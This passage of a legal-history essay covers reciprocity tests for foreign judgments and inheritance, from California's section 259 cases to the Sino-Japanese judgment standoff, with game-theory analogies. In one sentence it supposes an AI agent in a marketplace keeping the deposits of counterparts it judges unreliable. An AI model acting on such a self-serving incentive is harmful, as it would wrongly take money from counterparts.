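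In 1962 what is now the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, published a model statute on foreign money judgments. It did not require reciprocity, and neither did the 2005 update. According to Transnational Litigation Blog, 29 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the 2005 version by May 2026, and nine more still used the 1962 version. The other twelve rely on judge-made law.

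The statutes were meant partly to satisfy other countries' reciprocity tests. Ballard recounts that foreign courts had often refused American judgments because they doubted that American courts would enforce theirs. A written statute made American practice easier for foreign judges to understand, and leaving out a reciprocity condition gave them less to work out.

### The states that still require reciprocity

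Arizona, Florida, Massachusetts, Ohio and Texas have added lack of reciprocity as a general reason to refuse a foreign judgment. Transnational Litigation Blog listed the same five states in 2024 and 2026. New Hampshire's reciprocity provision covers only judgments from Canada.

Relying on a 2004 survey, Ballard counted eight states with an explicit provision, including Georgia, Idaho, Maine and North Carolina, which are not among the current five. Arizona, which is on the current list, was not yet one of the eight.

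The statutes also differed in how much choice they left to the judge. In Ballard's account, a Massachusetts court had to refuse a judgment if it found no reciprocity, while courts in Florida, Ohio and Texas could refuse but did not have to. This difference may matter less than it seems. Transnational Litigation Blog reports that American courts generally refuse recognition even when the ground for refusal is optional, unless the debtor should have raised the problem in the foreign court.

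Colorado's statute covered only judgments from countries that had a reciprocal agreement with the United States. No country had one, so the statute, read literally, could not apply to any foreign judgment. Colorado's courts recognized foreign judgments as a matter of comity instead.

### The first judgment from any country

None of the five states requires proof that the foreign country has already enforced an American judgment. If they did, they would have to reject the first judgment from any country, however willing its courts were to reciprocate. Two countries that both applied such a precedent-based test would be like two tit-for-tat players that each begin by defecting, because every refusal would justify the next. China's use of such a test led to this kind of standoff with Japan.

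A court that does not require reciprocity can break the deadlock by going first. In 2009 a federal court in California became the first American court to recognize a Chinese judgment, according to Wang's *Foreign Judgments in U.S. Courts*. The court did not need a Chinese precedent because California does not require reciprocity. Its decision gave Chinese courts an American precedent.

A law-based test also avoids the problem, as in *Ritchie*, because the judge can rely on the foreign country's general rules. But it can become circular if both countries use one. Suppose each country's courts must follow a law under which they enforce the other's judgments only if the other would do the same. Both countries would comply with their laws if they both enforced or both refused. Glass's Mirror policy had the same ambiguity when it was paired with a copy of itself.

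Spain's Supreme Court faced such a case in 1888, when it had to decide whether to enforce a Mexican judgment. Spanish law gave foreign judgments the same force that the other country gave Spanish ones, and Mexico had also made reciprocity its governing principle. The public official who argued for enforcement said that Spain should not stand in the way when nothing showed how a country treated Spanish judgments, especially a country so close to it in language and history. The court presumed reciprocity and ordered enforcement, partly because it knew of no Mexican decision refusing a Spanish judgment. A papal decree of 1820 had set a similar rule for the Papal States, telling courts to presume reciprocity unless they had a particular reason to doubt it.

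The following table shows how the three tests would treat France in 1895 and two countries that have never ruled on an American judgment.

| Test | France in 1895 | No past case, but the law clearly allows enforcement | No past case, and the law is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Precedent-based** | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| **Law-based** | Fails | Passes | Depends on the burden of proof |
| **Presumed** | Fails | Passes | Passes |

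### Why critics opposed the test

Gray's opinion for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Hilton* contains some of the best arguments against making a creditor prove a claim twice. It quotes Justice Joseph Story, who warned in 1834 that witnesses might have died and documents disappeared by the time of a second trial, so a judge who saw only the remaining evidence could reach the wrong result. It was also unclear whether the second court should use its own rules of evidence or those of the first.

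*Hilton* illustrates the difficulty. Part of the dispute concerned an 1873 contract and what Alexander Stewart, the firm's founder, had said about it in a private conversation. Hilton and Libbey complained that they had been unable to contradict Fortin's version in Paris. But Stewart had died in 1876, so nobody could have contradicted it at a new trial in New York either.

Critics also objected that the test saves a debtor from the consequences of choosing to do business abroad. They worried most about individuals and small firms, because they are less able to afford alternatives such as international arbitration. The test required judges to predict how a foreign court would rule.

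Wang studied 65 American lawsuits between 2013 and 2023 in which a Chinese judgment appeared. When someone was trying to collect money, it was usually one Chinese citizen pursuing another who had moved assets to the United States, often into real estate. Refusing to enforce a judgment in such a case for lack of reciprocity would protect a Chinese debtor from a Chinese creditor, with no American on either side.

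### The argument for bringing it back

Ballard argued that the critics gave too little weight to how foreign courts treated American judgments. A 2001 survey by the New York City bar association found that these courts often refused to enforce them. Common reasons included punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim, and American courts' broad claims of jurisdiction over foreign companies.

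In Ballard's view, the United States had also given away its bargaining power. It negotiated a judgments treaty with Britain in the 1970s, but the British withdrew after their insurers objected to the size of American jury awards. In 1992 the State Department proposed a wider treaty. European countries had little need for one, because American courts already enforced most of their judgments. A reciprocity condition would have given them more reason to negotiate.

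This is a reasonable account of why the talks went badly, but it doesn't show that reciprocity would have saved them. British insurers worried about paying large American awards. A threat to refuse British judgments would not have removed that worry, and it would have harmed mostly other people. A scholar Ballard cites also warned that there was little hard evidence for the common belief that American judgments did worse abroad than foreign judgments did in the United States.

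Fuller argued that lawsuits should end. Ballard replied that the rule against retrying cases was designed for courts within one legal system, and that different countries may properly reach different results on the same facts. He also asked why a creditor should expect better treatment abroad than foreign creditors receive in the court that issued the judgment. That argument is persuasive if the creditor represents the country, but less so for someone like Guyot, who was collecting a defunct glove maker's debts and could not change French law.

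Ballard's answer about small firms is weaker. Ballard argues that a reciprocity condition would add no significant expense because courts could already refuse foreign judgments on other grounds. But most of those grounds concern defects in the foreign court or the particular case. A reciprocity condition adds a separate dispute about foreign law even when the original trial was flawless.

### The 2005 proposal

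In 2005 the members of the American Law Institute voted narrowly to include a reciprocity requirement in their proposed federal statute.

Under a 2004 draft that Ballard reproduces, a court would have had to refuse a foreign judgment if it found that the country of origin would not enforce a comparable American one. To limit the harm, the draft required the debtor to raise the issue and let the court require security from the debtor in the meantime, which would make it harder to use the defense simply to hide assets.

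When there was no precedent, the draft let judges look at how the foreign country treated judgments from third countries. If its courts enforced those without a treaty, they would probably enforce American ones too. Lower-court rulings would settle the matter only if they formed a consistent pattern. A country that refused to enforce punitive damages would still qualify if it enforced the part of the award that compensated the victim. If the other country had its own reciprocity condition, an American judge could assume that the new statute satisfied it, which would break the circle described above.

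The draft still left two options for the burden of proof. Either the creditor had to prove that the foreign courts would reciprocate, or the debtor had to show "substantial doubt" that they would.

The final proposal, which Congress never enacted, put the burden of proof on the debtor, so courts would usually have enforced the first judgment from a country with no record of how it treated American judgments. But the creditor could still have faced an expensive argument about foreign law.

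### The Hague Judgments Convention

The debate has returned because of the Hague Judgments Convention, a 2019 treaty under which member countries agree to enforce one another's civil judgments. As of May 2026 the United States had signed it but not ratified it. If Congress passes a law to carry out the treaty, it will have to decide how American courts should treat judgments from countries that have not joined.

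The Uniform Law Commission's executive committee recommended ratifying the treaty on the condition that creditors could still use state law where the results were consistent with it. This would protect creditors who come from countries outside the treaty, but it would give those countries less reason to join. Transnational Litigation Blog gives the example of Indonesia, which refuses to enforce foreign judgments. A creditor could still enforce an Indonesian judgment in North Carolina under that state's version of the 2005 act, so Indonesia would gain nothing there by joining.

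Making reciprocity a national requirement would close that route, but the blog doubts that Indonesia would respond. Few creditors bring Indonesian judgments to the United States, so few people would press the Indonesian government to change its law. China already requires reciprocity and bought $67.7 billion of Indonesia's exports in 2022, more than twice as much as the United States did, yet Indonesia has not changed its policy. It also has not changed its policy to gain access to the European Union, where the convention is already in force.

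The blog acknowledges that a reciprocity condition has worked at least once, when California changed its law after the 1906 earthquake so that people could collect from German insurers. It still concludes that the certain costs of a national requirement would far outweigh its uncertain benefits. A strict version that accepted only judgments from treaty members would also have excluded those from Canada, Japan and Australia, which had not ratified the convention at the time of the blog's 2024 assessment.

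## California's inheritance statute and the problem of proof

Justice Gray found in one sentence that Canada reciprocated. California judges later had much more trouble answering a similar question about Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. The question arose under section 259 of the state's Probate Code, a 1941 law that let people abroad inherit from Californians only if their own countries let Americans inherit.

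### How the statute worked

An heir who lived outside the United States and was not an American citizen could inherit only if Americans could inherit in the heir's country "upon the same terms and conditions" as its own residents and citizens. The original law also required that Americans have the right to receive the money in the United States, according to the California Supreme Court's decision in *Estate of Knutzen* (1948). If these requirements were not met, the property went to the nearest relatives who qualified. If there were none, it went to the state of California, which lawyers call escheat.

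The legislature passed the law as an emergency measure. The California Law Revision Commission's *The Right of Nonresident Aliens to Inherit* (1959) reprints the legislature's explanation that foreign governments were seizing legacies and spending them on wars that might eventually reach the United States. The reciprocity test did little to prevent this, because an heir in a hostile country could still inherit if that country let Americans inherit, and section 259 did not stop the government there from confiscating the money.

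The statute did not say when the other country had to reciprocate. Courts settled on the date of death, even if conditions changed before they distributed the estate. In one case the heirs lived in Manchuria. When their relative died, the only Chinese state the court recognized was Nationalist China, which reciprocated. By the time the estate was ready to distribute, Communist China had been established and might not have reciprocated, but the heirs still qualified. Federal rules then kept the money in a blocked American account.

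The burden of proof changed twice. The 1941 law put it on the foreign heir. In 1945 the legislature began presuming reciprocity, so anyone opposing the heir had to show that the heir's country discriminated against Americans. The legislature also dropped the requirement about receiving payment. In 1947 it put the burden back on the heir.

The California Supreme Court's *Estate of Bevilacqua* (1948) defends this rule on the ground that foreign heirs can presumably learn about their own country's law more easily than Californians can. Ignazio Bevilacqua died in January 1944, leaving a wife and four adult children in Italy and a first cousin in California. Nobody offered any evidence about Italian law, so the court held that the cousin had shown enough of a claim to the estate to ask to administer it.

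The widow and children could not have presented the evidence themselves, because wartime law barred them from suing in American courts. The court answered that a federal official, the Alien Property Custodian, had taken over their claims and could argue for them.

### Who gained from a refusal

The custodian seized property in the United States that belonged to people in enemy countries, but could take an inheritance only if the foreign heir had a right to it. The federal government therefore argued in court that Nazi Germany let Americans inherit on equal terms. In some cases its opponent was California, which would get the money if Germany failed the test.

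The federal government took the opposite side in a later dispute, described in the California Court of Appeal's *Estate of Gogabashvele* (1961). It and California both argued that the Soviet Union did not reciprocate. David Gogabashvele, an American veteran, had died in a naval hospital, and the federal government claimed his savings and other personal property, worth $43,510, in return for his care. That claim depended on his Soviet relatives being unable to inherit. California claimed the entire estate.

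Relatives had similar motives. Charles Arbulich, a naturalized American, left everything to his father or, if his father died first, to his brother John in Yugoslavia. He left nothing to another brother, Thomas, who lived in the United States. After the father died, Thomas argued that Yugoslavia did not reciprocate. He won the whole estate in the California Supreme Court's *Estate of Arbulich* (1953).

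The Yugoslav ambassador testified that Americans enjoyed full inheritance rights. The court treated this as no more than conflicting evidence. It relied on a 1946 decree that required foreigners to get official approval to receive land under a will, and on currency laws that gave the finance minister almost unlimited discretion over payments abroad.

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that wrongly refuses a reciprocator also hurts itself, getting 1 instead of 3. California could profit from a wrongful refusal, although a judge made the final decision. An online marketplace would create the same incentive without that safeguard if it let an AI agent keep the deposit of any counterpart the agent judged unreliable.

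### Six answers about Germany

A 1923 treaty protected German heirs' rights to the proceeds of land in the United States, so most of the wartime disputes concerned money and other personal property. The California Supreme Court decided one of them in *Estate of Schluttig* (1950). Bertha Schluttig had died on April 3, 1945, a month before Germany surrendered, and the trial judge had found that neither Germany nor Austria reciprocated. The higher court upheld the finding, reasoning that Americans had no right to inherit if they could do so only if Nazi officials chose to allow it.

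The trial judge had not seen some of the best evidence. On appeal, the federal government produced inheritance certificates from German courts and 37 orders appointing people to look after property that Americans had inherited. An intermediate court thought this justified a new trial, but the California Supreme Court refused to consider evidence that the trial judge had not seen.

Similar evidence was available from the start in *People v. McGrath* (1951), a California Court of Appeal case better known as *Estate of Miller*. Alice Miller of Oakland died on April 22, 1942, and her surviving heir was a cousin in Germany.

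The federal government's main witness was a former Berlin judge named von Lewinski, who specialized in inheritance cases. He testified that German law did not distinguish between Germans and foreigners, and that he had personally handled about 600 transfers to American heirs before the United States froze such dealings in June 1941. The government also produced 57 certificates, 48 of them dated from 1942 to 1944, in which German courts had recognized heirs living in the United States. During the war the heirs received no money, but German courts placed their property with administrators instead of confiscating it.

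California's experts pointed to a 1938 German law that voided wills "grossly opposed to sound sentiment of the people". German legal commentaries cited bequests to enemy nationals as an example. But neither expert could name a case in which a German court had refused an American heir, and the trial judge found that Germany reciprocated.

The California Court of Appeal admitted this seemed incredible, especially since some of the heirs were Jewish. It suggested that Hitler might have kept the arrangement out of self-interest, because Germans stood to inherit far more from America than Americans did from Germany. It also held that the wartime freeze on payments did not count against Germany, since both countries had imposed one.

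A year later, the federal government lost again in *Security-First National Bank v. Clark* (1952), also known as *Estate of Peters*. The trial judge had found reciprocity for May 1944 after striking two Nazi laws from the evidence. One barred people who had lost their German nationality for disloyalty from inheriting from Germans, and some of those people might since have become Americans. The other gave a Jewish resident's estate to the German state, which could then provide for non-Jewish heirs living in Germany. The California Court of Appeal reversed the finding because either law could have left an American heir worse off than a German one.

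The courts also found that Germany did not reciprocate in January 1944 (*Estate of Leefers*) but did in November 1946 (*Estate of Reihs*, a California Court of Appeal case). The California Law Revision Commission lists another case, *Estate of Schneider*, in which the court found reciprocity for March 1945.

| Date of death | Case | Did Germany reciprocate? |
|---|---|---|
| **April 22, 1942** | *Miller* | Yes |
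| **January 15, 1944** | *Leefers* | No |
| **May 15, 1944** | *Peters* | Trial judge said yes, but was reversed |
| **March 1945** | *Schneider* | Yes |
| **April 3, 1945** | *Schluttig* | No |
| **November 24, 1946** | *Reihs* | Yes |

German law may have changed between some of these dates, but probably not enough to explain the whole pattern. The larger cause was that, until 1957, California courts treated the content of foreign law as a question of fact. An appeals court had to accept a trial judge's finding if substantial evidence supported it, and the finding applied only to that lawsuit. In *Miller* the California Court of Appeal conceded that each result would depend on "which set of experts the trial court may believe".

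### The proposal to hold the money

By 1959 the California Law Revision Commission, a state body that recommends changes to California law, had concluded that section 259 did more harm than good. Through it, California retaliated against the few countries that discriminated against Americans, but did so by overriding the wishes of the dead and disinheriting people who had no control over their country's laws. The section had led to many lawsuits with inconsistent results. An heir who won might still lose the money to confiscation, heavy taxes or an artificial exchange rate.

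Harold Horowitz, the law professor who prepared the commission's study, added that many inheritances were too small to pay for the necessary lawyers and experts. For those heirs, having to prove reciprocity amounted to being denied the inheritance. Horowitz also doubted that equal treatment meant much in a country where people could own very little.

The commission proposed replacing the reciprocity test with a test of whether the heir would actually benefit from the money. If not, a court would convert the inheritance to cash and deposit it in a California bank, where it would earn interest. The heir would have five years to claim it by showing that they would now benefit from it. For the next five years, the relatives next in line could claim it. After that, it would go to the state.

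Courts would start from a federal list to keep the inquiry simple. The U.S. Treasury already listed countries where it doubted that people could receive an American government check and cash it for full value. A court would presume that heirs in those countries would not benefit, unless they proved otherwise. The American Law Institute's later idea of a State Department list for foreign judgments would also have kept the inquiry simple.

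Holding the money makes a wrongful refusal less serious, because the court can correct it. But five years was short compared with the length of the Cold War. The Treasury's list included the Soviet Union, China and most of Eastern Europe, and an heir there could easily have run out of time. New York had a similar law with no apparent time limit.

The legislature did not repeal section 259, and its next important test concerned the Soviet Union.

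### Whether a Soviet heir's country could grant rights

Gogabashvele made his will the day before he died in August 1956, leaving everything to his sister in Soviet Georgia. He did not know she had already died. Her two children claimed the estate, worth about $68,500, and the trial judge ruled in their favor.

The California Court of Appeal reversed that decision in 1961. It could do so because the legislature had made foreign law a question of law in 1957, which let appeals judges do their own research. The change was meant to make results depend less on individual trial judges, but it also let three appeals judges replace a finding about inheritance with their own view of the Soviet system.

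Much of the opinion is about Soviet government in general. It describes the Communist Party's control of the courts, the secret trial of the former interior minister Lavrentiy Beria and demonstrations at the American embassy. Its central argument is that a claim is a right only if courts will reliably enforce it. The court reasoned that an American heir could have at most a privilege, because Soviet officials could change or ignore any law. It therefore gave no weight to examples of Americans who had received money from Soviet estates.

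The court also noted that Soviet wills needed approval from a government notary, which might discourage people from naming American heirs. Heirs abroad had only six months to claim an estate, while those living nearby did not need to make a formal claim. The Soviet government also kept some laws secret, and the court thought this made it impossible for outsiders to know Soviet law on any subject. Since the heirs had the burden of proof, this uncertainty counted against them.

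### What the heirs proved in Larkin

The California Supreme Court took up the same question in *Estate of Larkin* (1966). Two Californians had left estates worth about $55,000 in total to people in the Soviet Union. California argued that no amount of evidence could show reciprocity with a communist country. The court disagreed and examined the evidence in detail.

The main Soviet law on the subject, from 1922, listed areas in which the government could restrict foreigners' rights, such as movement and choice of profession. Inheritance was not on the list, but the law also did not say that foreigners could inherit. In *Gogabashvele*, the judges had refused to infer a right from this silence. The heirs in *Larkin* called experts who said that Soviet lawyers had always understood the law to give foreigners the same rights as citizens, apart from the listed exceptions. A new code that took effect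 in 1962 stated this principle explicitly.

These experts included Harold Berman of Harvard, John Hazard of Columbia and several Soviet jurists, one of whom had helped write the 1962 code. California's expert, a researcher at the Library of Congress, disagreed but acknowledged that most specialists did not share his view. The *Gogabashvele* court had relied mainly on the scholar Vladimir Gsovski, who had written in 1947 that foreigners were generally thought to have the right to inherit in the Soviet Union.

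The heirs then showed that Americans had been paid. Olga Kondratow received $8,600 from her brother's estate, and Allisa Warnke received $4,830.83 from her mother's. Vera Kalnins owned a six-room house that she could have sold for $24,000 but preferred to rent out. California found one American, Alexander Grant, who was having trouble with his inheritance. His brother had moved into Grant's half of their mother's property and was scaring off a buyer. But Grant's Moscow lawyers had repeatedly asked him whether he wanted to evict his brother.

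No reported Soviet decision expressly held that the 1922 law gave foreigners a right to inherit. Berman explained that notaries handled estates and that nobody had ever challenged their payments to foreigners. Under a test that required a precedent directly on point, this lack of disputes could have counted against the Soviet Union. But foreigners did appear as heirs in cases about other questions. In 1958 the Supreme Court of Soviet Lithuania ruled that a man could not disinherit his grandson, a foreigner living abroad, in favor of a stranger. According to the report of that case, foreigners inherited under the same conditions as Soviet citizens.

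The American heirs were not a random sample, since most had used the same association of Moscow lawyers, whose president testified in the case, and people who had received nothing would have been harder to find. But California would have gained from finding such people, and it conceded that it could not find a single American, or any other foreigner, to whom the Soviet Union had denied equal inheritance rights. That makes the concession stronger evidence than the payments.

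California also argued that the Soviet government could change its policy at any time. Justice Mathew Tobriner replied for the court that any government could change its laws. If the Soviet Union stopped letting Americans inherit, California's courts could then stop letting Soviet citizens inherit.

The *Gogabashvele* judges had distrusted a policy that the Soviet Union might follow only because it was good business, but the California Supreme Court thought a financial motive made the policy more secure. Game theory supports the Supreme Court's view, since tit-for-tat and program equilibrium both depend on players having a selfish reason to cooperate.

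In *Estate of Yarovikoff* (1966), a companion case to *Larkin*, the state pointed out that the heirs lived in Soviet Armenia, but the text of the 1922 law in the *Larkin* record came from the Russian republic's code. The California Supreme Court rejected the distinction.

The state then made similar arguments about Romania. In the California Supreme Court's *Estate of Chichernea* (1967), the heirs again won after presenting evidence from Romanian scholars and judges, court decisions and records of payments. The state again conceded that it knew of no refusal. Magdalena Chichernea died in April 1958, so her daughter and other relatives waited almost nine years for a ruling that they could inherit.

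### Equal to whom?

California's reciprocity test was whether Americans could inherit in a foreign country on the same terms as its own people. Oregon's statute originally compared the terms for Americans there with the terms on which that country's citizens could inherit in Oregon.

Suppose a country lets everyone, including Americans, inherit furniture and savings but not land. It passes California's test because it treats Americans and locals alike, but it fails Oregon's if Oregon would let that country's citizens inherit land.

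Taken literally, California's test would accept a country that had abolished inheritance for everyone. An AI agent using an equivalent test would count an unconditional defector as a reciprocator because the defector treats everyone equally badly. In *Larkin*, the California Supreme Court said it would almost certainly reject a country with no inheritance. It required that Americans be able to inherit property of real economic value, and that officials respect their rights in practice. The Soviet Union met this standard, since people there could own houses and savings, though not land or factories.

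Oregon's comparison is closer to reciprocity in the ordinary sense, but it requires legal systems to be more alike, and few communist countries could have satisfied it. By the 1960s Oregon had adopted California's comparison and added a requirement that foreign heirs receive their inheritance without confiscation.

### Two conditions that referred to each other

The Soviet Union also had a reciprocity condition, in a decree of April 1955 that let money from estates leave the country for foreign heirs "provided there is reciprocity with the appropriate foreign country". California would therefore let Soviet heirs inherit if Americans could inherit from Soviet estates, and the Soviet Union would send money to American heirs if Soviet heirs could receive money from America. Both sides would have complied with their own rules if both paid or if both refused. Two FairBots resolve a similar circularity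 through Löb's theorem, but a court needs another method.

In a footnote to *Larkin*, the California Supreme Court described the decree's condition as a currency restriction, which affected when money could leave the Soviet Union but not whether an American owned the inheritance. It also noted that Soviet authorities already regarded the United States as reciprocating. They ignored differences between American states, and a Soviet witness testified that even the *Gogabashvele* ruling had not changed their practice.

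The second answer is more convincing. In *Arbulich*, the same court had said that a right to inherit includes a right to receive the money, and had counted Yugoslavia's currency controls against the Yugoslav heir. The two cases differ because the Yugoslav finance minister could apparently refuse any payment, while the Soviet decree had a stated condition. But the circle broke because the Soviet Union kept paying after California had refused.

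The result could have been the opposite if the Soviet Union had responded to *Gogabashvele* by stopping payments to Californians. California would then have had good evidence for refusing the next Soviet heir.

### How the test ended

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld section 259 in *Clark v. Allen* (1947). Justice William O. Douglas, who wrote the opinion, called it "farfetched" to argue that California was interfering in foreign affairs. At the time, the test seemed to require courts to do little more than read foreign statutes.

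Douglas changed his mind after seeing how state judges applied such laws. In *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968), relatives in East Germany challenged Oregon's statute after an Oregon court refused to let them inherit personal property. Douglas wrote for the majority that Oregon had intruded on foreign policy, which the Constitution leaves to the president and Congress. He did not overrule *Clark*, but said it had considered only the wording of California's law, not its application.

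His opinion, which the California Court of Appeal's *Estate of Kraemer* quotes at length, gives examples from several states. One California judge refused to hear a legal argument and said, "No, I won't send any money to Russia!" A Pennsylvania judge worried that the money would buy bullets to be used against his son. Some of these remarks came from states that held money for foreign heirs instead of requiring reciprocity, so the commission's proposal might not have kept politics out of the courtroom either.

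The California Court of Appeal applied the ruling to California in *Kraemer* in 1969. Ida Kraemer, who lived in East Germany, was the only heir of her son Harry, a naturalized American who had died in Los Angeles County. The state claimed his estate. The court held that section 259 was invalid because it was essentially the same as the first part of Oregon's law, and Ida inherited everything.

Justice Reppy agreed with the result but thought a narrower version of the test might have survived. In his view, state judges could read another country's written law to see whether it treated Americans and its own residents alike, and perhaps hear experts explain it. They could not investigate whether foreign officials applied that law honestly, as *Larkin* had required, because that meant judging the credibility of another government.

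A court limited to written law would have been easier to mislead, because it would have had to accept a country that promised Americans equal treatment but denied it in practice. It might also have rejected the Soviet Union before 1962, when equal treatment depended on how officials interpreted an ambiguous law. The California legislature later repealed section 259.

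## China's precedent test and its standoff with Japan

California's judges eventually accepted expert opinion and payment records as proof of reciprocity, but Chinese courts were much harder to satisfy. China's law on foreign judgments has included a reciprocity condition since the 1980s, but no creditor was reported to have met it before 2013. Japanese courts, which rarely reject foreign judgments, refused Chinese ones because China had refused theirs.

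### A condition nobody could meet

Under China's Civil Procedure Law, a court can enforce a foreign judgment on the basis of a treaty or "the principle of reciprocity", which the law doesn't define. It must refuse if enforcement would violate basic principles of Chinese law or harm the country's sovereignty, security or public interest.

China has 35 treaties that cover the enforcement of judgments, according to the *December 2025 Update* (2025), the latest edition of a list of cases from the legal website China Justice Observer. China has no such treaty with Japan, the United States, Germany, Singapore or South Korea, so creditors with judgments from those countries depend on reciprocity to enforce them in China.

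Gan (2023), in *Introductory Note to the Conference Summary of the Symposium*, writes that China's highest court, the Supreme People's Court, at first required a past case in which the other country had enforced a Chinese judgment, a test known as precedent-based reciprocity. But Elbalti (2020), in *Some Thoughts on the Sino-Japanese Reciprocal Recognition Dilemma*, finds that courts were often stricter. They usually noted that there was no treaty and concluded from that alone that there was no reciprocity.

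In 2011, a Shenzhen court refused a South Korean judgment even though the creditor had submitted evidence that South Korea had recognized a Chinese one. Chinese courts also refused British and Australian judgments, although courts in those countries don't require reciprocity and would have been open to Chinese judgments. The Korean refusal was wrong even under the test Chinese courts were supposed to apply, and the others were wrong under any test based on the foreign country's law.

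### How the refusals began

The standoff with Japan started in the port city of Dalian, where Gomi Akira, a Japanese citizen, asked a court to enforce a Japanese judgment in a dispute between Japanese parties. The court asked the Supreme People's Court for guidance and learned that it could not enforce the judgment without a treaty or established reciprocity. It rejected Gomi's request in November 1994.

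Gan says the Supreme People's Court found no reciprocity because no Japanese court had ever enforced a Chinese judgment, but Elbalti says the court never explained its finding. Either way, China was not retaliating, because Japanese courts had not yet ruled on whether China reciprocated.

Japan also has a reciprocity condition, but it is far milder. The country's 1890 code required a treaty, and lawmakers dropped this requirement in 1926 (Elbalti 2019, *Foreign Judgments Recognition and Enforcement in Civil and Commercial Matters in Japan*). Since 1983, Japan's Supreme Court has asked whether the other country's courts would likely recognize a similar Japanese judgment under conditions "not substantially different" from Japan's. This test is based on law but also considers what foreign courts do in practice, and it does not require a past case.

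Japanese judges have applied the reciprocity requirement generously. In 1987 a court in Nagoya ruled that West Germany met it because it was "highly probable" that German courts would recognize Japanese judgments. Most German scholars thought that they would not.

Two Japanese courts applied the same test to China and reached opposite conclusions. On July 15, 2002, the Osaka District Court found that China reciprocated. The Osaka High Court reversed the decision on April 9, 2003, after examining the Chinese rulings and finding no precedent or authoritative interpretation suggesting that China would recognize a Japanese judgment. The next year, a court in Beijing refused to accept a Japanese judgment even as evidence, again citing the lack of a treaty and of reciprocity. Chinese courts do not normally apply recognition rules to foreign judgments offered only as evidence.

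Xia Shuqin, a witness to the 1937 Nanjing massacre, won defamation damages in a Nanjing court from Japanese defendants who had not taken part in the case, including a publisher. As 清河 and 粟津 (2015) report in a Japanese commentary, the Tokyo District Court refused on March 20, 2015, to enforce the judgment because there was no guarantee of reciprocity. The Tokyo High Court agreed that November.

The Tokyo courts had invited Xia's side to show that China had recognized any foreign judgment on the basis of reciprocity, but Xia's side could not. A court in Wuhan had recognized a German court's appointment of an insolvency administrator on that basis in 2013, but nobody had published the ruling and few people had heard of it. A single German case might not have persuaded the judges that China would treat Japan the same way. Still, Xia lost partly because Chinese practice was hard for outsiders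 to learn about, which neither Xia nor the defendants could change.

### Why neither country could go first

By 2003 each country's test led back to the other's refusals:

1. A Japanese judge asks whether Chinese courts would probably recognize a Japanese judgment. They rejected Gomi's and have rejected other countries' judgments too, so the judge refuses to enforce a Chinese one.
2. A Chinese judge asks whether Japan has ever enforced a Chinese judgment. It has not, so the judge refuses to enforce a Japanese one.
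3. The new Chinese refusal becomes evidence for the next Japanese judge, who has even more reason to refuse.

The courts could go on like this indefinitely. A creditor could not break the cycle with better evidence about the other country, because each country really was refusing the other's judgments.

Replacing China's test with a law-based one would not necessarily have helped. Japanese law allows courts to enforce a Chinese judgment if China reciprocates, and Japanese courts had held that China does not. A Chinese judge might conclude that Japan passed after reading only its code, but would probably conclude that it failed after also reading the Osaka ruling.

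Elbalti suggests a way to end the standoff that relies on the difference between the two tests. A Chinese court that wanted a precedent had to wait for one, but a Japanese court needed only to find Chinese recognition likely. It could reason that enforcing a Chinese judgment would give Chinese courts the precedent they wanted, which would make them likely to enforce Japanese judgments. Under this approach, a Japanese court would consider how China would treat Japanese judgments after Japan had enforced a Chinese one, rather than how China treated them at the time, as the Tokyo courts did. Critch and colleagues' program that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other will too" applies much the same test.

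This would have been risky in 2015. By then, courts in Shenzhen and Shenyang had each refused to recognize a South Korean judgment, after South Korea had recognized a Chinese one.

### What happened when foreign courts went first

Several countries recognized Chinese judgments first, usually because their own law did not prevent it. A Berlin court recognized one in 2006. A federal court in California enforced another in 2009, in *Hubei Gezhouba Sanlian v. Robinson Helicopter*, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2011. Singapore's High Court followed in 2014. Elbalti found that whenever Chinese courts accepted a foreign judgment up to 2019, the creditor had won by proving that the other country had already enforced a Chinese one.

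| Country | Its first recognition of a Chinese judgment | Later refusals in China | First Chinese recognition in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Germany** | 2006 | Beijing, 2010 (faulty delivery of court papers) | Wuhan, November 2013 |
| **United States** | 2009 | Nanchang, April 2017 | Wuhan, June 2017 |
| **Singapore** | 2014 | None reported | Nanjing, December 2016 |
| **South Korea** | Before the 2011 refusal | Shenzhen, 2011; Shenyang, 2015 | Qingdao, March 2019 |
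| **Israel** | Before the 2017 refusal | Fuzhou, 2017 | None known by the end of 2025 |

The delay was nearly three years for Singapore, about eight for the United States and at least seven for South Korea. During that time, creditors from a country that had already cooperated could still lose.

The American cases show how much depended on the judge. Conventus Law describes two creditors who both relied on *Hubei Gezhouba*, a California case that enforced a Chinese judgment, to prove that the United States reciprocated. On April 20, 2017, a court in Nanchang refused to recognize a Pennsylvania judgment without explaining why that case was insufficient. On June 30, a court in Wuhan recognized a California judgment, reasoning that *Hubei Gezhouba* was a precedent for enforcing Chinese judgments and therefore established reciprocity.

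The Nanchang court may have thought that a California ruling was weak evidence about Pennsylvania, since American states have separate laws on the subject. But Pennsylvania did not require reciprocity either, so the creditor would have passed a law-based test. In 2018 a Shanghai court enforced a judgment from a federal court in Illinois, and later American creditors have generally won on reciprocity. When they have lost or recovered only part of the money, it has been for other reasons. In one case the American judgment was still under appeal, and in another it included punitive damages.

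In August 2017, a court in Wuxi refused to enforce a $73 million California judgment because it was not yet final. The court has since enforced the judgment, according to ip fray's *Chinese court enforces $73 million U.S. judgment* (2025).

The Fuzhou court refused to enforce an Israeli judgment even though an Israeli court had already enforced a Chinese one. At the end of 2025, China Justice Observer's list contained only two decisions between the countries.

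Chinese courts seem to have begun responding to foreign precedents only after policy in Beijing changed. The Berlin ruling had no visible effect on reciprocity for seven years. A Chinese court first accepted reciprocity in November 2013, a month after President Xi Jinping finished announcing what became the Belt and Road Initiative, a plan to expand trade and infrastructure links with other countries. Elbalti allows that the timing could be a coincidence, but the Supreme People's Court later explicitly tied its new approach to the initiative. A creditor in those years still seems to have needed a precedent to win.

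### How China loosened its test

The policy shift reached the courts in stages. In June 2015 the Supreme People's Court told judges that, for countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, they could grant reciprocity first, relying on the other country's commitment to return it.

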